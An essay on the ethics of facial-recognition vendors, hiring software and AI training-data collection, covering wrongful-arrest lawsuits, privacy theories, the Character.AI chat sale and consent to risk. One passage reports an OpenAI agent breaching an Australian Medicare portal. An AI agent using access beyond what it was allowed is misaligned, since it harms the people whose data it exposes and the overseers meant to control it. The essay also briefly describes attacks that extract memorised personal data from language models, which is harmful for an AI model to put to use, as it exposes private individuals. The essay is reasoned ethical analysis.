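Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent six days in jail in 2022 over handbags stolen in Louisiana, where he had never been. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, a detective in Jefferson Parish had identified him with Clearview's software and told the judge only that the name came from "a credible source". Reid sued the sheriff, the detective and others, and the sheriff's office paid him $200,000 without admitting fault. Biometric Update names no vendor among the defendants.

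Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Uniting Now's *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026) reports that a face recognition search had linked the suspect to two men, and Kilmer chose Osorio. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

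Vendors' absence from these suits is weak evidence that they wronged nobody. The suits rely heavily on constitutional rights, which mainly limit what public officials may do, and a company can wrong someone without violating the Constitution.

### Whether the vendor does the harm

Dillon would never have become a suspect without the vendor's software, so the vendor was causally relevant to his arrest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from causing a harm in the narrower sense involved in doing harm. The company that made the restaurant's camera was also causally relevant to the arrest, but nobody thinks it jailed Dillon. This counts against the harshest view of the vendor, that it jails innocent people together with the police.

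The vendor is closer to the harm than the camera maker because its product suggested the wrong man. In this respect, the vendor is more like an informant who gives police a neighbour's name. An informant who presents a guess as knowledge wrongs the neighbour, even though the officers make the arrest. One who says "he looks a bit like the man in the picture, but please check" does much less wrong, and perhaps none.

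On this account, how the software presents its results matters a great deal. Some systems show similarity as a percentage and others as a number from zero to 1,000. A vendor that shows a percentage, knowing that officers will read it as the chance of guilt, resembles the overconfident informant. A warning in the contract does little to correct this misreading if the officer never sees it.

Even so, the informant does not make the arrest. West Fargo's police had the match with Lipps and decided against bringing charges, so the software did not force Fargo's police to act against her. The vendor gives police misleading information about an innocent person. That is a serious wrong when police are likely to act on it, but it is a different wrong from jailing her.

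Whether the vendor does the harm does not depend on whether it profits, because the same people would go to jail if it gave its software away.

### Whether the vendor only enables it

A vendor will prefer to say that it supplied a lawful tool and the police misused it. Many people think enabling harm is easier to justify than doing harm, because the user has their own duty not to harm anyone. For example, we do not normally blame a mapmaker when a burglar uses the map.

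Cases in which the vendor warned the user give this account its best support. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief*, which concerns a murder case in Cleveland, says that Clearview includes a disclaimer with its search results that they are not a reliable identification. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), from NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, says the detective in that case knew that the search result was only a lead. He still told the judge that police had "received an identification", and did not mention face recognition. The detective seems much more to blame than the vendor.

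However, police keep ignoring warnings that a face match is only a lead. Osorio says that the Florence police department's own policy treated matches only as leads. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer testified that an arrest based on a face match required corroboration and that he had none. A vendor can reasonably be surprised the first time police ignore a warning, but after many public cases the vendor can expect some officers to ignore it, and repeating the warning does not show that the vendor has taken reasonable care.

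A vendor has other options. It could stop showing percentages, reject photographs below a certain quality, require officers to record independent evidence before it releases a name, and suspend police forces that break the rules. Dillon's lawyers complain that the training materials for FACES make the user responsible for deciding whether two faces match, but set no quality threshold and no procedure for doing so. They add that professional face examiners have averaged error rates of about 30% in simulated searches, so telling an officer to look carefully is a weak safeguard.

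The enabling account therefore works best when an officer had to evade the vendor's safeguards, and less well when the vendor expects the misuse and could cheaply prevent it. Profit matters because a vendor that earns more from careless customers has a reason to leave safeguards out.

### Whether the vendor shares in the police's wrong

A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a stranger has done nothing wrong if the stranger later breaks into a house with it. But if the stranger first says which house he means to break into, the shopkeeper who sells it to him shares in the burglary. The crowbar contributes equally in both cases, but the shopkeeper knows what it is for only in the second. Philosophers call it complicity when a person shares in someone else's wrong by knowingly contributing to it.

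The face-search company is somewhere between these two shopkeepers. It expects police to jail ten innocent people a year, but it may not know which forces will do it, and nobody knows who the ten will be. Its conduct is harder to defend once it learns that a particular force arrests people on matches alone. Dillon's complaint links the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to his own case and to that of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail. Payne (2026), *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports another botched investigation by that sheriff's officers, which cost the man they investigated $45,000. A vendor that keeps providing searches to a force with such a record, without new conditions, can hardly claim ignorance of the risk.

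That supplier may not be the vendor. Idemia's algorithms run inside FACES, but the Pinellas County sheriff operates the system, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies had access to it in 2022. In Dillon's case, one agency ran the search and another sought the warrant. If Idemia cannot cut off an individual agency, the Pinellas County sheriff is better able to prevent misuse and may be more complicit when it continues.

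A vendor may reply that the police would have bought the same software from a competitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Frances Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have killed the prisoner in the same way. Howard-Snyder says this does not reduce Franz's guilt at all. Franz does the killing himself, so the case does not settle what an enabler may do. But we would not excuse a getaway driver just because the gang had another driver ready. A vendor that knowingly serves a reckless police force is more like the driver than the mapmaker.

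A vendor can be complicit in a user's wrong only if the user has done wrong. Suppose police check a match carefully, find that the candidate lives nearby and has no alibi, and arrest him on good evidence, but he is innocent. He has suffered a terrible misfortune, and the state may owe him compensation, but if the officers acted properly, there is no wrongdoing of theirs for the vendor to be complicit in. Some of the company's ten jailings may be like this.

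Profit gives a vendor a stake in the sales and a stronger duty to help the victims, but it does not by itself make the vendor complicit. Some of these contracts might also contribute little to safety because they bring in so little money. Jefferson Parish awarded Clearview a $25,000 contract, an eighth of what the sheriff's office later paid Reid. West Fargo's police paid Clearview $1,000 in 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*.

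If a vendor spent the whole $25,000 on AI safety, it would save two lives in expectation, by Kosonen's estimate of $12,500 per life. Someone who counted Reid's jailing as equal to a death could accept that trade, but a threshold deontologist who requires ten lives for each jailing could not. The $1,000 would save less than a tenth of a life. These two contracts may not be typical, and vendors may earn much more elsewhere, but a vendor could probably drop its most careless customers without much loss to its research.

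### When the software makes the decision

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of hiring software, for discrimination rather than suing the employers who used it. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

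In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. She ruled that Workday could count as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because Mobley had alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged forty and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

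If Mobley is right about how the software worked, Workday has a much weaker claim than a face-search vendor that someone else made the decision, because an employer who never sees a rejected application cannot correct the software's mistake. The employer is still responsible for choosing to hand over the decision, but the vendor comes closer to doing the harm itself rather than only enabling it.

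Something similar can happen in policing without anyone intending it. Dillon's lawyers describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment. An officer who treats a match as conclusive has in effect let the software choose the suspect. The vendor has a stronger defence than Workday if its product encourages officers to keep investigating after a match, and a weaker one if it encourages them to stop.

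In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare portal. There was no user between OpenAI and the harm, so the company cannot say that a customer ignored its warnings, as a face-search vendor can, or that an employer chose to rely on its recommendations. It can say that it did not want the breach, but a company can do harm without intending to. The argument that a developer only supplies tools for others to use has little force when the developer's own system carries out the act.

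### Which links matter

Selling face search does not in itself breach a constraint, because police can use it to find leads and then investigate them. The vendor breaches one when an innocent person goes to jail because of something the vendor controlled and had good reason to expect. This can be misleading scores, high error rates for one group that the vendor knew about and hid from its customers, or continued service to a police force that the vendor knows makes arrests on matches alone. The vendor does not share in the wrong when a detective conceals evidence from a judge despite safeguards that usually work.

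By these standards, the face-search company probably wrongs many of the ten. It expects the jailings and could limit sales to police forces that require other evidence before an arrest, but it keeps its current terms because they earn more. The police wrong the same people, often more seriously, but that does not excuse the company. Someone who thinks the constraints don't apply to enablers would disagree, but would then have to accept that the company may knowingly contribute to any number of wrongful arrests, as long as a police officer always makes the final decision.

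## Whether collecting personal data for training infringes a right to privacy

Clearview AI's software led police to Angela Lipps and Randal Reid. The company can say that police made the arrests, but it collects the photographs in its database itself, before any officer runs a search. Developers of language models collect text in much the same way. If people have a right to privacy that covers this material, the developer itself infringes it.

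### What developers collect and what models reveal

Much of the data comes from web scraping, in which a program visits web pages and copies what it finds. The European Data Protection Board issues guidance on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list public registers, news sites, social media, forums and personal blogs among the usual sources. A program that follows every link it finds can cover a large part of the internet, so the developer may have little idea whose data it holds.

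Face databases also come from scraped data. Solove and Hartzog (2025) report in *The Great Scrape* that Clearview scraped more than three billion images. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* explains that the company saves public photos containing a face, along with identifying information.

Several technology companies also planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could read in users' private accounts, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). Those accounts contain messages from people who have never used the agent and probably don't know about it.

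Although a language model learns to predict text rather than store it, it can memorise some training passages and repeat them word for word. Researchers test for this by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses this test on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model. It calls a passage "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A low *k* is more worrying because a name and phone number from a single page might identify someone, whereas a common phrase would not.

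In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, which found that larger models memorise more and that models are more likely to memorise text repeated in the training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model more likely to output memorised text by making its predictions more uncertain.

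These tests can overstate the problem. Luo and colleagues, cited in the same review, argue that prompts often contain cues to the answer. A model that sees a woman's full name and her employer's web address may guess her email address without having memorised it. But even a very low rate of memorisation affects many people. A model trained on ten billion pages would expose a thousand of them if someone could make it repeat one in ten million.

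### Four accounts of the right

Suppose Nadia posts about her depression on a public web forum, with her name and photograph. One developer copies her post to train a chatbot, and a face-search company copies her photograph. Philosophers disagree about whether either infringes her right to privacy, because they disagree about what that right protects.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the right to privacy protects nothing that other rights don't already protect. *The right to privacy unveiled* describes her view as reducing privacy to a cluster of property rights and rights over one's person. A stranger who reads my diary wrongs me because the diary is mine. On this view, Nadia has little to complain about, since neither company takes anything from her or touches her. She may own the copyright in her post, but that would give her a complaint about property. Thomson's view therefore does not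 easily explain why the face-search company seems to do something worse than the chatbot developer. Only the face-search product lets a stranger who photographs Nadia in the street find out who she is and that she has been depressed.

Many other philosophers think privacy is control over information about oneself. Nadia chose to tell the readers of a forum, but both companies pass on, or may pass on, her information without giving her a choice. Critics of this account point to cases in which someone could easily access personal information but never does. If the developer stores Nadia's post and nobody ever sees it there, she has lost some control, but it is odd to say that she has lost privacy. The account also seems to imply that too many acts infringe privacy, since a neighbour who tells a friend about my new job also takes some control away from me.

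*Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* summarises Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the social norms of its setting, rather than on who has it. People on Nadia's forum share their troubles to get and give support, so a police search for suspects clearly breaks the norms of that setting. Training a chatbot on their posts probably breaks them too, though less obviously, because people who post on the open web have long accepted that search engines will copy their pages. But norms change. If companies scrape for long enough, people will come to expect it, and their right to privacy will have shrunk because companies ignored it. A defender of Nissenbaum therefore needs a way to say that some new norms are bad.

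Marmor (2015), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, bases the right on our interest in having reasonable control over how we present ourselves to others. We have that control only if we can predict roughly where information about us will go. Someone violates the right by changing where information can go in a way that unjustifiably reduces other people's control. Face search does this to almost everyone whose photograph is online, because it lets strangers identify people they see in the street and look up their past. Training a chatbot on Nadia's post hardly affects how she presents herself unless the chatbot repeats it.

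Marmor's account best explains the difference between the two companies. But because it includes the word "unjustifiably", whether a company has violated the right depends on whether it had a good enough reason. A developer can therefore accept all of Marmor's account and still argue that its safety work is a good enough reason.

### Data that people had already made public

Clearview defends its scraping by saying that it searches only publicly available data, and OpenAI has defended its own scraping in much the same way. This defense has some merit. Nadia published her post so that strangers could read it, and a historian who reads thousands of old blogs does not wrong the people who wrote them. It isn't obvious why a program should need permission just because it reads faster than the historian.

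Solove and Hartzog answer that people rely on obscurity. Someone may take out the trash in pyjamas because hardly anyone will be looking, but would behave differently if cameras recorded the street and a company analysed the footage. Online, people expect a limited audience for a limited time, and they edit or delete what they no longer want seen. A scraper keeps the old version and takes it out of the context in which it was sensible to share. This is a good reply to Clearview, whose product removes obscurity, but it is weaker against a chatbot that never mentions Nadia.

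Solove and Hartzog want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage scraping in the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses. They oppose a ban because it would cripple web search and hinder journalists and researchers. An AI developer could argue that preventing a catastrophe is in the public interest. That argument is stronger for a laboratory that scrapes data to study dangerous behaviour in models than for one that trains a commercial chatbot and spends part of the revenue on safety.

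Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, once ran an app called Radar that analysed public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the author's followers. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but within days people had started a petition against the app. The philosophers Rumbold and Wilson also criticised it, and *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* broadly agrees with them. On a common view that Mainz describes, inferring personal information about someone infringes their privacy rights if they did not mean to disclose it, which would explain the objection. However, the app drew conclusions about named people and passed them on, which training a language model usually doesn't do.

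### Data that no person reads

Some philosophers hold that obtaining information invades privacy only if whoever obtains it can understand it. On this view, a photocopier does not invade anyone's privacy by copying a love letter, and a person loses no privacy when a computer processes her online post along with billions of others.

Chopra and White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that whether an artificial agent's access to personal data infringes privacy depends on what the agent can do and what its owner allows it to do, regardless of whether a human also had access. An AI system that reads email could report the sender to the police, which a photocopier copying a letter cannot do. Their test also explains why a spam filter, which can only move messages into a folder, bothers few people.

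To train a system that detects dangerous requests, a developer might copy private messages without asking. It might then argue that the dangerous messages it found justify the collection. *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, which compares data-mining with the East German secret police opening letters, rejects that reasoning. Even if a search marks someone as a suspect, that result is not sufficient legal grounds for having breached his privacy. The developer needs a justification that it could have given beforehand to everyone whose messages turned out to be harmless.

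A better defence for developers is that most individual texts barely change the model trained on them. If the developer removed Nadia's post and trained the model again, the new model would be almost identical. The model learns from her post and many others how people tend to write about illness, and its users learn nothing about her. This defence seems right for most text, but it fails for passages the model memorises, and the developer may not know in advance which ones those will be.

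The EDPB has also published guidelines on when data is anonymous. According to the Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can use it to single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. A chatbot might count as anonymous if its developer worked hard to prevent memorisation, but a face database never could, because its purpose is to single people out.

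### What regulators and courts have decided

The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines say that publishing something does not amount to agreeing to have it scraped. The EDPB expects most private developers to rely on "legitimate interest" instead. A developer must then have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer that uses only text people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights would generally pass. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards, would fail.

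Nadia's post would raise a further problem because it concerns her health. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data, with a limited exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) adds that accidentally collecting sensitive data may not be unlawful if the developer took strong measures to keep it out.

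The guidelines also require the interest to be real and present, not speculative. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), finalised in November, keep a similar condition. A developer that cited a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction might well fail it. A developer that wanted to detect attacks on a computer system would have a stronger case, because the EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example of an interest that may be legitimate.

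Regulators have been stricter about private messages. In December 2026 the Data Protection Commission said that training on them is "a serious intrusion" and does not comply with the GDPR, and that the companies it had spoken to had agreed not to do it. By contrast, in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused, in interim proceedings, to stop Meta from training on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram.

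Clearview has lost repeatedly, though mostly over whether a country's privacy law applies to it at all:

- In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to do so. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the rest of the case back. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Clearview's appeal reached court on 19 October 2026. The company denies that it monitors people's behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.
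- In Canada, British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected Clearview's appeal in February 2026. The court said that on the company's argument, any firm that gathered personal information with a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy laws, as Greer (2026), in *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches*, reports. An Alberta judge had also ruled against the company in 2025, but found parts of the province's privacy law unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech says California appeals court*.
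- In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people whose photos it had used. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* says the judges thought someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits.

The law doesn't settle the moral question. Canada's federal privacy law and many American state laws exempt publicly available information, while the GDPR mostly does not, and Nadia's moral claim against a developer can hardly depend on which law applies to the developer. Lawmakers also have to write rules that regulators can enforce, so they may forbid some harmless scraping or permit some that wrongs people. The rulings still have some moral relevance on Nissenbaum's and Marmor's accounts, because the law affects what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data.

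### How the right compares with the right not to be jailed

Whichever account is correct, the right not to be jailed for someone else's crime is much stronger than a right against scraping. A person who is wrongly jailed never gets that time back, while most people whose posts help train a chatbot never notice any effect. The GDPR lets a company's legitimate interests outweigh people's interests in their data, but nobody thinks a company's interests could justify having an innocent person jailed.

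The privacy right also varies in strength with what the developer collects. It is weakest for public text that a model is unlikely to repeat, stronger for a photograph that goes into a face database, and strongest for private messages and medical records. A threshold deontologist could accept a fairly small safety gain as a reason to use public text but require a large one for private messages.

Even a weak right may be hard to override, because scraping affects so many people. Suppose a developer scrapes 100 million people's data, and each infringement is a millionth as serious as a wrongful jailing. Together, the infringements are as serious as 100 jailings. If saving ten lives is needed to justify each jailing, the developer must save 1,000 lives, so research that saves 8,000 in expectation would justify the scraping. But if each infringement is a hundred-thousandth as serious as a jailing,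 the developer must save 10,000 lives, and the same research would fall short. Nobody can measure the seriousness of scraping that precisely. Someone who refuses to add up many people's tiny chances of being saved could also refuse to add up tiny infringements. Refusing both would weaken the objection to scraping, but also the developer's case for the research.

Even a weak right to privacy rules out infringements that the developer could easily avoid. The European Data Protection Board suggests filtering out phone numbers, skipping sites whose owners object to scraping, using synthetic data and letting people opt out before collection begins. A developer that does none of this cannot justify the infringement by the value of its safety research, because it could do the same research with less intrusion. It may also be unable to make amends later, since current methods cannot easily remove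 one person's data from a trained model.

When a face-search company adds someone's photograph to its database, that person loses some privacy and is also exposed to a small risk of wrongful arrest. Clearview's software could point police to Randal Reid, who was wrongly arrested, only because its database held a photograph of him. A company that wants to justify collecting photographs by the benefits for safety has to count wrongful arrests as well as the loss of privacy.

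## Whether anyone agreed to these harms

A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to an operation, though the same cut on an unwilling stranger would be a serious crime. The right not to be cut belongs to the patient, and once he waives it, the surgeon does not infringe it. If the people in a face database had waived their rights, the face-search company would not need to show that its research saves 8,000 lives, and it would not owe them compensation unless it had promised some.

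A waiver is valid only if the person understands what he is waiving, chooses freely and is able to refuse. It also covers only what he agreed to, so a patient who agrees to knee surgery has not agreed to hip surgery.

### Terms of service

Companies that train AI on their users' data usually point to terms of service, which hardly anybody reads. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a social network they had invented. On average, the students spent 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least fifteen minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

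People can agree to terms they haven't read, as they do when they rent a car, if the terms contain no surprises. Someone who uses a chatbot expects the company to store her chats so she can return to them. She may not expect the company to train a model on them, and even a careful reader of the terms can't tell whether the model will later repeat what she wrote.

Some users choose AI products more freely than others. The journalist Sigal Samuel argues that fear of falling behind at work often leads people to use technology they would rather avoid. This pressure does not always invalidate consent, since people who take a job because they need the money can still consent to it. The objection is stronger when an employer requires its staff to use a product.

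A company can also change its terms after people have come to depend on the product. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained its models on most consumers' chats, announced that it would do so unless they opted out. The permission was switched on by default in the notice, and it covered only new chats and old ones that the user reopened. Anyone who read the notice could refuse and keep using the product, but those who clicked through without reading can hardly have understood what they were accepting.

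Kentucky has made a more serious allegation against Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. According to Mondaq, the state accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model. If this is true, users had no chance to refuse, because they had already written the chats when the company found a new use for them.

### The sale of Character.AI

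Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform and its users' chats up for sale. It had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that children had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

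Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In November it nevertheless signed a $10 million sale contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it as a bidder. The sale depended on a court order that would let Character.AI transfer the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about privacy and consent would lapse once the sale closed.

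The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that one of their complaints was that the buyer would not have to delete chats when users asked. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

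Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a higher bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that under-18s' accounts will not move. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

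The company is right that a user who wants to go on talking to a character needs somebody to keep the chats, and many privacy policies warn that data may pass to whoever takes over the business. But a user who gave her chats to one company because of its promises has not agreed to let another company hold them without those promises. Leaving out minors' accounts only partly answers the strongest objection, because the attorneys general also objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are now adults.

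Character.AI could have asked each adult user for permission before moving the chats and deleted those of anyone who did not reply, but that would probably have lowered the price. A developer that collects private messages for safety research should expect the same problem. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell whatever is valuable, even if the developer sincerely promised to keep the messages private.

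### People who signed nothing

Suppose a user tells a "therapist" character about her brother's drinking. She can waive her own right to privacy but not his. People generally don't think they need permission to confide in a friend about their family, but unlike a friend, the company that runs the character may train a model on the conversation or sell it to a stranger. The brother can't object to either, because he doesn't know the conversation happened.

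People whom police jail after false matches are even further from having agreed to the harm. Angela Lipps was not a customer of Clearview or of the police force that used its software, and she could not have avoided arrest by giving up a product. Even if she had agreed to let a website show her photograph to the public, she would not have been agreeing to go to jail for someone else's fraud.

Everyone exposed to an AI catastrophe is in a similar position. Samuel argues that using an AI system does not amount to informed consent, and that even if it did, it would be consent to that system and not to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Samuel is replying to people who take usage numbers, such as ChatGPT's 100 million active users within two months of its release, as proof that the public accepts what AI companies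 are doing. The reply seems right, because a person can want a translation program without wanting artificial general intelligence. It applies to paying customers as much as to people who have never used a chatbot. Customers help fund the project through their subscriptions, but this does not mean they have agreed to it, just as paying taxes that help fund a war does not mean agreeing to the war.

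Daily Maverick quotes a podcast speaker who complains that "basically six people" are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. The speaker exaggerates, since governments and investors have a say too. But no developer could get informed consent from all eight billion, because small children cannot give it. Requiring everyone's consent would also let a single person stop the project by refusing.

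### Why a strict consent rule fails

Some moral theories forbid imposing serious harm on anyone who has not agreed to it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers what might happen if a powerful AI system followed such a theory. Some philosophers have used this rule to argue that it is wrong to have children, because every life contains serious harms and nobody can consent before they exist. D'Alessandro also points out that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such acts would leave almost nothing permitted. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would be almost as restrictive, since nobody could drive to work without first asking every pedestrian along the way.

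So the lack of consent can't by itself show that a developer is doing wrong. But a driver exposes each pedestrian to only a tiny risk, whereas Carlsmith, who works for a frontier developer, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a risk as large as the one he fears. Both the driver and the developer need something that can stand in for consent when nobody can get it from everyone, and the developer needs it more.

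### What people would have agreed to

Doctors operate on an unconscious patient because he would agree if he were awake. They can't ask him, and the operation is for his own good. But the face-search company could ask people before adding their photographs to its database, and its research mostly benefits people other than those the police jail.

Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

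A defender of hypothetical consent can reply that it is meant to test whether a policy is fair to each person, not to create a contract. D'Alessandro quotes a test of this kind from T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. But it is hard to decide which refusals are reasonable. D'Alessandro warns that an AI system certain of its own principles might dismiss human dissent as irrational. A company certain of its one-in-a-million estimate could dismiss a wrongly jailed man's objection in the same way.

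### Permission from voters

Voters and their representatives can authorise things that some people oppose. If a legislature allows police to use face search under strict conditions, and police follow those conditions but still arrest the wrong person, he is in much the same position as someone a fair court wrongly convicts. He has suffered a terrible mistake, but under rules he had some say in making.

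That authority does not let a majority vote away an innocent person's right not to be jailed. A majority may also be too willing to accept false matches that mostly affect a minority. Permission to search for suspects does not include permission to arrest them on a match alone. The face-search company would also need voters to have considered its actual proposal, in which wrongful arrests help pay for AI research.

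Samuel thinks the larger project of building advanced AI needs democratic permission. Inventors have rarely asked for it, but most inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and governments have made treaties about nuclear and biological weapons, which could do enormous harm. Samuel accepts that most people do not understand the technical details, and wants voters to choose the general direction and specialists to handle the rest. This is a reasonable division of labour, but authorising a risk to everyone would take more than one country's voters, since American voters can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Kenyans.

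### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This explains why drivers need not ask pedestrians for permission. Most pedestrians also drive, take buses or buy food that arrives by lorry, so they gain from a system that puts them in some danger.

To see whether the face-search company could say the same, suppose all its customers are American police forces and the 340 million people in the United States share the risk equally. Over twenty years, police wrongly jail two hundred of them, so each person runs a 1 in 1.7 million risk of being wrongly jailed. In return, each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe falls by one in a million. Most people would accept that, since death is far worse than a few months in jail.

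The exchange is still much worse than the company's own figures imply. Of the 8,000 people the research saves in expectation, only 340 are American. The rest live in countries where the product puts nobody at risk. If the research instead lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, it saves about three Americans in expectation, while police jail two hundred.

The risk is also unlikely to be spread equally. In the British tests described earlier, the false positive rate was far higher for Black women than for white people. Suppose half of the jailings (an invented figure) fall on a group of one million people whose faces the software often confuses. The research would save one member of that group in expectation, while police would jail a hundred. The group would benefit on balance only if death was more than a hundred times as bad for its members as a wrongful jailing. Some people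 might think death is that much worse than the single night Robert Dillon spent in jail, but probably fewer would think it is that much worse than Jalil Richardson's three months.

D'Alessandro endorses a related idea from the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that, other things being equal, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand. A drive to the shops may change which children are born, and some of them will suffer, but this effect does not make anyone more likely to suffer. Face search does raise some people's risk of harm, so the company could use Unruh's idea only if it counted the research as part of the same act and could show that the research more than offset the added risk to each of them. That is doubtful for the group of a million.

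### Whether the people in jail would have taken the bet

The research also protects the ten people whom police jail this year. Before their arrests, each of them might have accepted the trade if everyone faced an equal risk of jail. Once in jail, nearly all of them would refuse it, because they know the outcome and still get only a one-in-a-million reduction in their chance of dying.

The company can't hold the ten to a bet it never offered them. It could reply that someone who loses a fair bet cannot demand his stake back. That is true of people who placed a bet, but the ten are more like Dworkin's owner, who never made the Monday sale.

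They would also have had no reason to accept the company's current terms if they could have asked for better ones. They could have asked it to sell only to police forces that require other evidence before an arrest, and they would probably have wanted compensation too, for the same reason people insure their homes. Paying each of the two hundred the $200,000 that Randal Reid received from the sheriff's office would cost the company $40 million over twenty years, on top of the $100 million for the research at Kosonen's rate. A company that offers neither safeguards nor compensation can't plausibly claim that the people in jail would have agreed to its terms.

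## Whether a constraint covers harms that are only probable

When the face-search company signs a contract with a police force, it does not know whether that contract will put an innocent person in jail. Suppose that one search in 10,000 leads to a wrongful jailing. Any single search then has a 99.99% chance of wronging nobody, but the chance that 50,000 searches all wrong nobody is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. The company expects ten wrongful jailings a year, which at this rate means 100,000 searches, and its chance of getting through a year without one is about 1 in 22,000.

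If the company knew that a particular search would lead to an innocent man being jailed, a constraint would forbid it to provide that search. What the constraint requires is less clear when the company knows only the probability of that outcome.

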